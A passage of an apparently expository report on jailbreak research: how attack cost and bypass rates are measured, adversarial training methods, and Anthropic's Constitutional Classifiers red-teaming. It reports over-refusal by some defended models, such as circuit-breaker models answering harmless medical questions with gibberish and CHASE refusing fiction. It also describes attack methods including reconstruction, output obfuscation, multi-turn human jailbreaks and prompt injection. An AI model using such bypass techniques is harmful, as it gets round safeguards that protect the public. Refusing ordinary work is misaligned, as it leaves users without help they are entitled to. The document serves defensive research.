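Counting only calls to the target understates the resources some attacks need. To bypass 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, one attack called the target once per request, but called another model, which wrote its prompts, an average of 17.5 times. A second attack needed up to 13 calls to the target and only about seven to the other model. He and colleagues report the two kinds of call separately because an attacker may be able to make many of one kind but few of the other.

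*Risk Under Pressure*, by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), instead measures the computation an attack uses in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4.8 trillion for 300 tokens. The total includes the target model, any model that writes prompts, the search for better prompts, and the grader. The paper plots the bypass rate against this total and notes how much computation an attack needs to reach 50%.

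Measuring computation can reveal differences that a count of attempts hides. Three attacks each succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests within ten steps against a version of the open model Tulu 3 with no safety training. To reach 50%, however, a set of templates needed 9.2 trillion operations per request, while a search using the model's internal calculations needed 59.3 trillion. In another comparison, a model without extra safety training resisted one attack better than its safety-trained version at low computing budgets but worse at high ones, so measuring the rate at a single budget would have missed the change.

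The computing total can also be misleading. The same kind of search took 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version. Much of that increase must come from running a model about 15 times larger. The larger model did resist the search better, since the attack's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, but the improvement was smaller than "20 times" suggests. With templates, the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

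The better measure depends on what limits the attacker. For a commercial service, it makes sense to count calls to the target model, because the company can count and restrict them and outsiders usually don't know how much computation each response takes. Computation is the better measure when attackers run the model themselves. Neither measure gives the cost of an attack in money or includes the time a skilled person spends devising it.

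### How precise a bypass rate is

If the requests are a random sample and the measured rate is *A*, an approximate 95% confidence interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

on either side, where *n* is the number of requests. Nguyen and colleagues' result for plain repetition, 50% of 50 requests, has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/50), or about 14 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 36% to 64%. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests. Collecting more responses to the same 50 doesn't help much, because it provides no information about requests that aren't on the list.

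The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near zero, as it can be for the most resistant models. If none of 50 requests succeeds, the formula gives a margin of zero. But a team would see no successes about one time in 20 even if the true rate were nearly 6%.

A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. With 50 requests for each attack and rates near 50%, the margin on the difference is about 20 points. The gaps in Nguyen and colleagues' reversal, 32 points one way and 50 the other, are larger than that, although the researchers didn't repeat the experiment and don't claim statistical significance. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found the random changes ahead of the pruning search by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls. With 200 requests, the margin on that gap is almost five points, so the two attacks could be equally good. (These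 margins treat the two sets of results as independent. Using the same requests for both attacks usually makes the difference somewhat more precise.)

He and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample from the original list of requests 2,000 times, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculated the rates each time. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The broad patterns remained, but the intervals of some attacks overlapped. Because the method reuses the same responses, it doesn't measure how much the rates would change if the team ran the attacks again or used another grader.

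## Adversarial training: closing known bypasses and testing for new ones

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model to refuse attacks that are known to work on it. A red team collects prompts that got past the model's refusals. The developer pairs each prompt with the response the model should have given, usually a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. The red team then attacks the new version, and the developer adds any attack that still works to the next round of training.

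Retesting the new version with the same prompts shows only whether the model has learned them, so the red team also needs harmful requests and kinds of attack that weren't in the training data. Most tests use static attacks, which the testers fix in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker responds to the model or its defence, as a determined person would. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an adaptive test in which researchers train a new attacker model from scratch against each defended model. They train the attacker on 15 harmful requests and test it on 85 others, so its score on the 85 shows whether it has found a general weakness.

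### What the training minimizes

Adversarial training sets an attacker and a developer against each other. In simplified notation, the developer tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_i \max_{a\in A} L\big(\theta;\,a(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L\big(\theta;\,u_j,\,v_j\big)\right]$$

*θ* is the model's parameters, *x*ᵢ is a harmful request and *y*ᵢ is the response the developer wants. *A* is the set of possible attacks, and *a*(*x*ᵢ) is the prompt that attack *a* makes from the request. The loss *L* is high when the model is unlikely to give the desired response. The attacker picks the attack that raises the loss most (the "max"), and the developer adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low under that attack (the "min"). The second sum covers the loss on legitimate requests *u*ⱼ with good answers *v*ⱼ, and *λ* sets how much they count.

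A common choice for *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired response. Suppose a model refuses a request with 90% probability when asked plainly, 50% inside a role-play and 5% in code. The losses are about 0.11, 0.69 and 3.00, so the attacker picks the coded version. If training raises the refusal probability for that version to 80%, its loss falls to 0.22. The role-play now has the highest loss, so the next round of training concentrates on it.

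Nobody can find the true maximum, because *A* would have to include every prompt that anyone could write. Developers instead use a program that searches for strong attacks, so the model may get little training against attacks the program wouldn't find.

Without the legitimate requests, a model could reduce the first sum to almost nothing by refusing everything. A training set of only attacks and refusals could also teach the model to refuse any prompt containing a story or a block of code. The mix therefore needs ordinary conversations, and ideally harmless requests that look like attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious, so a defender that refuses everything loses.

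### R2D2: a pool of attacks that changes during training

Along with HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues published an adversarial training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It generates attacks with GCG, the automated string search from the AdvBench paper. GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, which was too slow to run from scratch at every training step.

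The researchers instead kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 training steps, their program drew eight attacks from the pool, improved them with five rounds of search against the current model, and then updated the model. Every 50 steps, it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole training run took 128 chip-hours, while running eight complete searches at every step would have taken over 1,300.

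Each update reduces the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)-\log p(r\mid x)+L_{\text{useful}}$$

Here *x* is the attack prompt, *t* is the harmful text the attack tries to elicit, and *r* is a fixed refusal. The first term pushes the model away from *t*. It is about 4.6 if the model has a 99% probability of producing *t*, and about 0.01 if the probability is 1%. The second term pulls the model toward the refusal. The third trains it on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

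Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no training to avoid harmful answers. The table gives bypass rates on HarmBench's text requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, the attack in the training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Search that starts from human-written jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
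| Prompts revised by an attacker model (PAIR) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Branching search by an attacker model (TAP) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 lowered every bypass rate, but only slightly for PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to write fluent prompts that look nothing like GCG's strings. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

The gain also depended on the type of request. When asked plainly, Zephyr complied with 83% of HarmBench's standard requests and R2D2 with 1%. For contextual requests, which come with a background text, the rates were 86% and 48%.

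The loss in usefulness is harder to estimate. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, Mazeika and colleagues scored the R2D2 model at 6.0 and Mistral's own chat version at 6.5, a difference of 0.5 points. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) also gave R2D2 a 6.0 but scored the same Mistral chat model at 7.6, which makes the loss about three times as large.

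### Rapid Response: retraining a filter from one example

R2D2 prepares a model for attacks before anyone uses it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that some attacks will get through anyway, and test how well a developer can block them after seeing only a few examples. Their best method retrains the safety classifier that screens prompts and leaves the model itself unchanged.

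The researchers used six known attack strategies, including encoding, nested fiction and multi-turn persuasion, and gave the defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model summarized how the example worked and wrote imitations of it for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers trained the classifier on the examples and imitations, plus an equal number of harmless messages. They then set its threshold so that, on the training data, the system refused no more harmless messages than before.

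The bypass rate fell by 99.6% on average across three models when the same strategies were used on new requests, and by 93.6% when the strategies were altered, for example by using a different cipher. An attack that had worked on 60% of requests would therefore work on about 0.2% with the same strategy and 4% with an altered one.

Training on the imitations accounted for much of the classifier's resistance to bypasses. When the researchers trained it only on repeated copies of the original examples, the average bypass rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. The imitations helped this much even though many were poor and some no longer contained the harmful request. A simpler defence, which blocked prompts that matched certain text patterns, also did well against the original strategies but was much less effective against the altered ones.

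These results don't show that the filter would stop someone trying to get around it. The researchers chose the altered versions themselves, and they warn that attackers who understand the defence may be able to design attacks against it. The low rate of false refusals is also less reassuring than it looks, because the harmless test messages came from the same collection as the training messages. That collection had little inappropriate content, so few of the harmless test messages would have looked suspicious.

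Patching also works only if the developer notices an attack in time. Peng and colleagues think patching suits cases where each bypass does little damage, or where an attacker needs help over a long period. If a single answer could directly cause great harm, a patch may come too late. Developers can instead train filters on synthetic attacks before release, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers, without waiting for the first real attack.

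### Changing what happens inside the model

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer passes to the next. Some defences train on these activations directly instead of searching for adversarial wording.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the attacker alter the activations. Let *f* be the part of the model that turns a request *x* into activations, and *g* the part that turns activations into an answer. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* that makes a chosen harmful answer *ỹ* likely:

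$$\min_{\delta}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\quad\text{where }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The limit *ε* keeps the change small. The attacker minimizes the loss here because it is low when the harmful answer is likely. The developer then trains the model to refuse even with the change in place, and hopes that many jailbreaks disturb the activations in similar ways, so that one kind of training protects against all of them.

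Calculating a small change to the numbers inside the model is much quicker than searching for words. On Llama 2 7B, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and did as well or better on all but one measure. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded 14.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% after the new method. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

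Zou and colleagues use a method called circuit breakers, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Training uses two sets of examples. The first contains harmful answers, and training rotates the model's activations on them until they are at right angles to the original model's, which usually makes the output incoherent. The second, called the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, and training penalizes any change in the model's activations on them. The method does not need examples of attacks.

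The table compares circuit breakers with R2D2. All three models derive from Mistral 7B.

| Attack | Ordinary chat version | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP prompts made for another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Average of nine attacks and plain requests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained against, but much worse against PAIR and TAP. The models had different training before the defences were added, so not all of the difference is due to the defences. Circuit breakers lowered the MT-Bench score only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53.

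### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI first gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a scoring model with access to the policy rewards good answers.

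Reasoning before answering can help against attacks that disguise a request, because the model can check what is being asked before it responds. In OpenAI's example, the model o1 decodes an encoded message in its private reasoning, identifies the request as one the policy forbids, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 beat GPT-4o at both refusing jailbreak prompts and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Most defences improve one of these at the expense of the other. But o1 was also better at reasoning in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning OpenAI's safety policy.

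*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a variant in which a stronger reasoning model teaches a weaker one. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts. The paper attributes the trained models' unsafe behavior to the base model, which suggests that learning to reason about safety doesn't fully replace what a model learned earlier.

### Human attackers and defences that had passed automated tests

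By mid-2024, several defences had bypass rates close to zero in automated tests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red-teamers attack four of them. The first two were circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The third, DeRTa, trains a model to start refusing even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth, Cygnet, is a Gray Swan model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. All four tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B.

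For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three people separately tried to bypass the model's refusal, each with 30 minutes and no limit on messages. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o confirmed it. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as bypassed if any of the six worked.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers |
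|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (from its developers' tests) | 70.4% |

About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, whereas all six automated attacks used only one. Cygnet also looked safer than circuit breakers alone in the automated tests, but people bypassed it more often.

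Li and colleagues caution against reading the table as a direct comparison between people and programs. The people were limited by time and the programs by computation, and two of the programs could use the model's internal workings. They also didn't report a human bypass rate for Llama 3 without a defence, so the table doesn't show how much each defence helped. One tester thought latent adversarial training made the model only marginally harder to break than normal Llama 3, though others rated the trained model stronger than most they had tested.

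Testers reported that the circuit-breaker model could respond with gibberish to a harmless question about what doctors do, because the answer might mention disease. One tester said that, as a user, they would avoid all of these models because they were too safe. The benchmark scores had not reflected these problems, since adding circuit breakers to Llama 3 had lowered its MT-Bench score by only 0.05 points.

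In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most.

### Training against automated attackers since 2025

Human red-teamers are too slow and expensive to supply attacks throughout training, so recent methods train a language model to do it. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for every bypass. If the defender trains at the same time, the attacker has to keep finding new weaknesses, which approximates the "max" in the objective better than a fixed list of attacks would.

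*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that attacks tend to become less diverse when the attacking and defending models train together, which may leave the defender unprepared for unfamiliar attacks. It also finds that a model without refusals still has to learn how to exploit the defender's weaknesses to be a good attacker.

*CHASE* (2026) reports better protection against unfamiliar attacks. Its attacker found attacks without jailbreak templates, and training the defender against them also protected it against other types. But the defender began to refuse harmless fiction, role-play and games. The paper presents these refusals as a trade-off for the method's strength, because jailbreaks often use those framings, but people who use a model to write crime fiction would have good reason to object.

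Some defences may not need examples of attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the components a model uses to relate one part of a text to another. After training only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training also included two kinds of jailbreak. It let through 98.5% of benign prompts but had a false refusal rate of about 10% on a separate measure of over-refusal.

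The best method can also depend on the model. Activation consistency training teaches a model to keep its activations similar with or without an attack in the request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* compares it with a related method, BCT, using fixed attack templates and harmful requests that weren't in the training data.

| Model | No added defence | Activation consistency | BCT |
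|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |

Both zeros have confidence intervals that reach 3.8%, and all of these figures come from static attacks, which are the easier test.

OpenAI has used automated attackers to train its commercial models. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned to write prompt injections, rather than jailbreaks, by competing with a varied group of defender models. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks, so doing nothing was a poor strategy. In a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

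OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Because GPT-Red also supplied the training data, this result is weak evidence of how the model handles other attackers. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection test, the model had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier, which is better evidence of a general improvement. OpenAI also tested for false refusals and found that normal capabilities were unaffected.

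Success against prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks. An agent that finds a stranger's instructions in a file can ignore them and continue with the user's task. When the user makes the suspicious request, the model has to decide whether to help, and refusing a legitimate request leaves the user without help.

The best current evidence on harmful requests to leading models shows a similar gap between old attacks and adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), mentioned earlier, tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Static attacks that disguise the text almost never worked, and most of the remaining bypasses came from attacks that repeatedly revise their prompts. We would expect this pattern if developers had blocked the known attacks first, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

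The two families of attack that the researchers ran on all three models had a bypass rate of 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. A developer therefore has to repeat the old tests on every new model, even if an earlier model passed them.

### The case for raising the attacker's cost

Many developers accept that they can't block every attack. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company argues that repeated training is still worthwhile because each round makes attacks more difficult and expensive.

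OpenAI's automated attacker has advantages over outsiders. It can try an attack in a simulator, read the Atlas agent's private reasoning to see why the attack failed, and revise it before the final attempt. When the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent against them and released the new version to all Atlas users. If OpenAI can keep finding attacks first, outsiders have to work harder to find one that still works.

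Suppose adversarial training cuts a jailbreak's chance of success from 20% to 1% per attempt, and attempts are independent. An attacker then needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, up from 5. Casual attackers may give up, and a company running a commercial service has more chances to notice the failed attempts and suspend the account.

This protection is weaker when attackers can share a jailbreak, because only the first of them has to find it. It is also weaker against a well-funded group that needs only one dangerous answer. And a low bypass rate in automated tests doesn't guarantee that a jailbreak takes much effort to find. The six automated attacks together succeeded on only 10% of requests against latent adversarial training, but Li and colleagues' successful human attacks against it took an average of 17.3 minutes.

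## Constitutional Classifiers: testing and retraining a filter around the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a better filter around it. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since early 2025, attackers have got past several versions, and Anthropic has redesigned the system in response. It has also published how much computing these versions use and how often they refuse harmless requests, so readers can check whether a lower bypass rate came with more false refusals.

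### Why universal jailbreaks matter

Anthropic is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* defines as methods that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. The paper's threat model is a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to this person, who needs help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is right.

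The researchers illustrate this with a simple model in which every step of a process has to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with a full answer from a model without safeguards, and a 50% chance with an answer half as detailed. Against the filter, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, which is roughly what their most successful tester managed. The average chance per step is then

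$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5=0.77$$

For a process with 50 steps, the filter cuts the attacker's chance of success from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 1 in 470,000 (0.77⁵⁰). With only five steps, the chance falls from 77% to 27%. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake by asking again, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

### How the filter learns what to block

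The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filter should block or allow. In the chemical weapons version, the blocked categories include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and the uses of common medications.

A version of Claude without safety training writes example requests and answers for every category. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Including examples of allowed content improved the classifiers' resistance to attacks by over 40%, probably because it trained them to distinguish harmless from harmful chemistry more precisely.

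Anthropic uses these examples to train two classifiers, each a modified language model. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the response as Claude writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability *p* that the complete response will be harmful. The system cuts the response off at the first token *t* where

$$p_t>c$$

Lowering the threshold *c* blocks more harmful responses but also more legitimate ones. The filter has to stop a harmful response early, because the user can read everything written up to that point. In a test on 10,000 responses to attacks, 1.17% revealed harmful information before the filter stopped them.

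When someone finds a new attack, Anthropic can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This applies the loop used in adversarial training to the filter.

### The first bug bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype in the bug bounty mentioned earlier. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and had at least three blocked. Anthropic told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions.

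To grade the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question, then used its answers to write a rubric listing the key information a harmful answer would contain. A language model checked how much of that information appeared in each submission. A submission passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. FAR.AI has since reused this grading method in its own tests.

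Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract gives the low end of that range, over 3,000 hours. The estimate relies partly on hours that 69 participants reported themselves, so it may be too high.

Of the 113 reports participants submitted, none had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had them for at least seven. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five questions. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest one and more than 30 answered the easiest.

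Anthropic's researchers argue that some of the passing answers were not very useful, because participants had reworded questions until they sounded harmless or had obtained very long answers that matched the rubric through their length. The researchers then tested a sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system to see how much each safeguard contributed.

| Version | Prompts that got a passing answer |
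|---|---|
| No safety training, no filter | about 16% |
| Safety training, no filter | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even with no safeguards, only about 16% of the prompts got a passing answer, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much. The filter's 0.5% is still a large improvement on 14%, but that doesn't mean the filter stopped 99.5% of attacks that would otherwise have worked.

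The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary claude.ai traffic. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, so the bounty didn't show that a practical filter would be as hard to break.

### The automated test with and without the filter

Anthropic next trained classifiers that refused far fewer legitimate requests. They covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested them with about 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts aimed at ten questions. The researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model without safeguards. Some of these prompts used methods missing from the classifiers' training data.

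According to Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Both figures are shares of attack prompts, so they aren't comparable with bypass rates based on how many requests on a long list an attack worked for. No single way of disguising a request worked on all ten questions.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. This increase wasn't statistically significant.

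Harmless requests were refused more often when they were about chemistry. In 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% of the requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance to attacks, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from the smaller classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

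### The public demonstration of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants had to get a detailed answer to each one before moving to the next. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It called a second borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change the prompt for other questions. The other two participants' methods didn't meet its definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

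Demonstration participants had an important advantage over most bounty participants, who got feedback once and could then resubmit. In the demonstration, an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have updated the filter and investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers.

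Even so, the demonstration made the earlier result look much less convincing. In the bounty, 183 people had failed to find a universal jailbreak for one very strict prototype. A week of public testing, involving a similar number of hours, showed that such jailbreaks existed for a system of the same design.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further tests showed that the old classifiers were vulnerable to two kinds of attack, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* described in January 2026. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material and have the model put it back together. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer. Both worked because the old classifiers examined prompts and responses separately.

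These attacks also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The researchers didn't find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two suggests that an attacker could find a method that lowers the model's capability less.

Anthropic first switched to a single "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. A coded answer is easier to recognize when the classifier also reads the instructions for the code. But this classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and the system needed 50% more computation than before.

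To use less compute, Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable in the first stage because it didn't refuse anything itself.

In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier. A probe applies a simple formula to the activations that Claude already produces as it works. If *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe's score is

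$$z_t=w\cdot\psi_t+b$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The paper estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is difficult because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin in the same way, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Anthropic therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gives each position a weight in the training loss:

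$$\text{weight}_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

Here *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score, and the sum covers every position in the exchange. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, the third gets over 99% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a high weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

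In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

### What each version gained and cost

For these tests, Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to at least six of eight questions. The compute figures in the table are relative to the old design with separate input and output classifiers.

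| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Nobody got passing answers to all eight questions, which would have counted as a universal jailbreak. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers and one for the exchange classifier.

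Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system in its own test. Opus 4 takes more computing to run than the model in that test, so the same filter would be a smaller percentage of the total, but the table also shows a large reduction on a common scale.

The improvement in false refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the small sample in the 2025 test, while Anthropic measured the 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The table's 0.073% for the separate classifiers is a better baseline and gives a drop of about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage version. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the production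 figures are not exact false refusal rates.

There are too few vulnerabilities to show conclusively that the final system is the hardest to break. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The comparison with the two-stage system is even weaker, since that system's rate would have produced only 1.7.

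For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions with their rubrics, and paid more for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have made attackers more effective, so the results may understate the improvement.

Even with better classifiers, Anthropic has to choose how cautious to be. It blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic later added another classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

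### What a search that finds nothing can show

Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *N* hours is

$$e^{-rN}$$

which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*N*. The 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore good evidence against a rate higher than about one per 580 hours. They can't rule out a rate of one per 1,000 hours, at which a test of that length would still find nothing about 18% of the time.

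If testers find universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, as the demonstration suggested, the same formula gives them about a 28% chance of finding none in a 4,720-hour bounty. The two 2025 results could therefore have differed by chance, even if the filters were equally hard to break.

Discoveries don't come at a steady rate. All four people who completed the demonstration did so in its last two days, probably because participants had been learning what worked. A thousand people who each try for an hour are likely to repeat one another's failures, while a small team working the same total hours can build on what it learns. Skill matters at least as much as this learning. Against the two-stage system, bounty participants found no jailbreak that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks,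 although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

A search that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore evidence about attackers like those who took part, using the methods available at the time. It doesn't rule one out, and it is weak evidence of how well the filter will hold up once someone shares a working jailbreak. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack has since produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed that these jailbreaks would have met its bounty's standard. The attack took specialists months to develop, however, and Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people.

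### Who set the test

Anthropic chose the questions, wrote the rule for a pass and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. These decisions affected the headline results. Its 2025 paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions, but the bounty required success on all ten. If seven had been enough, up to nine reports might have qualified.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made a related objection when the first results came out. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's focus on complete success makes sense for a novice who needs help with 50 steps, but less sense for a trained chemist who is stuck on one. The 2026 paper partly addresses this by also reporting attacks that got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, but an attack that reliably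 got five still wouldn't count.

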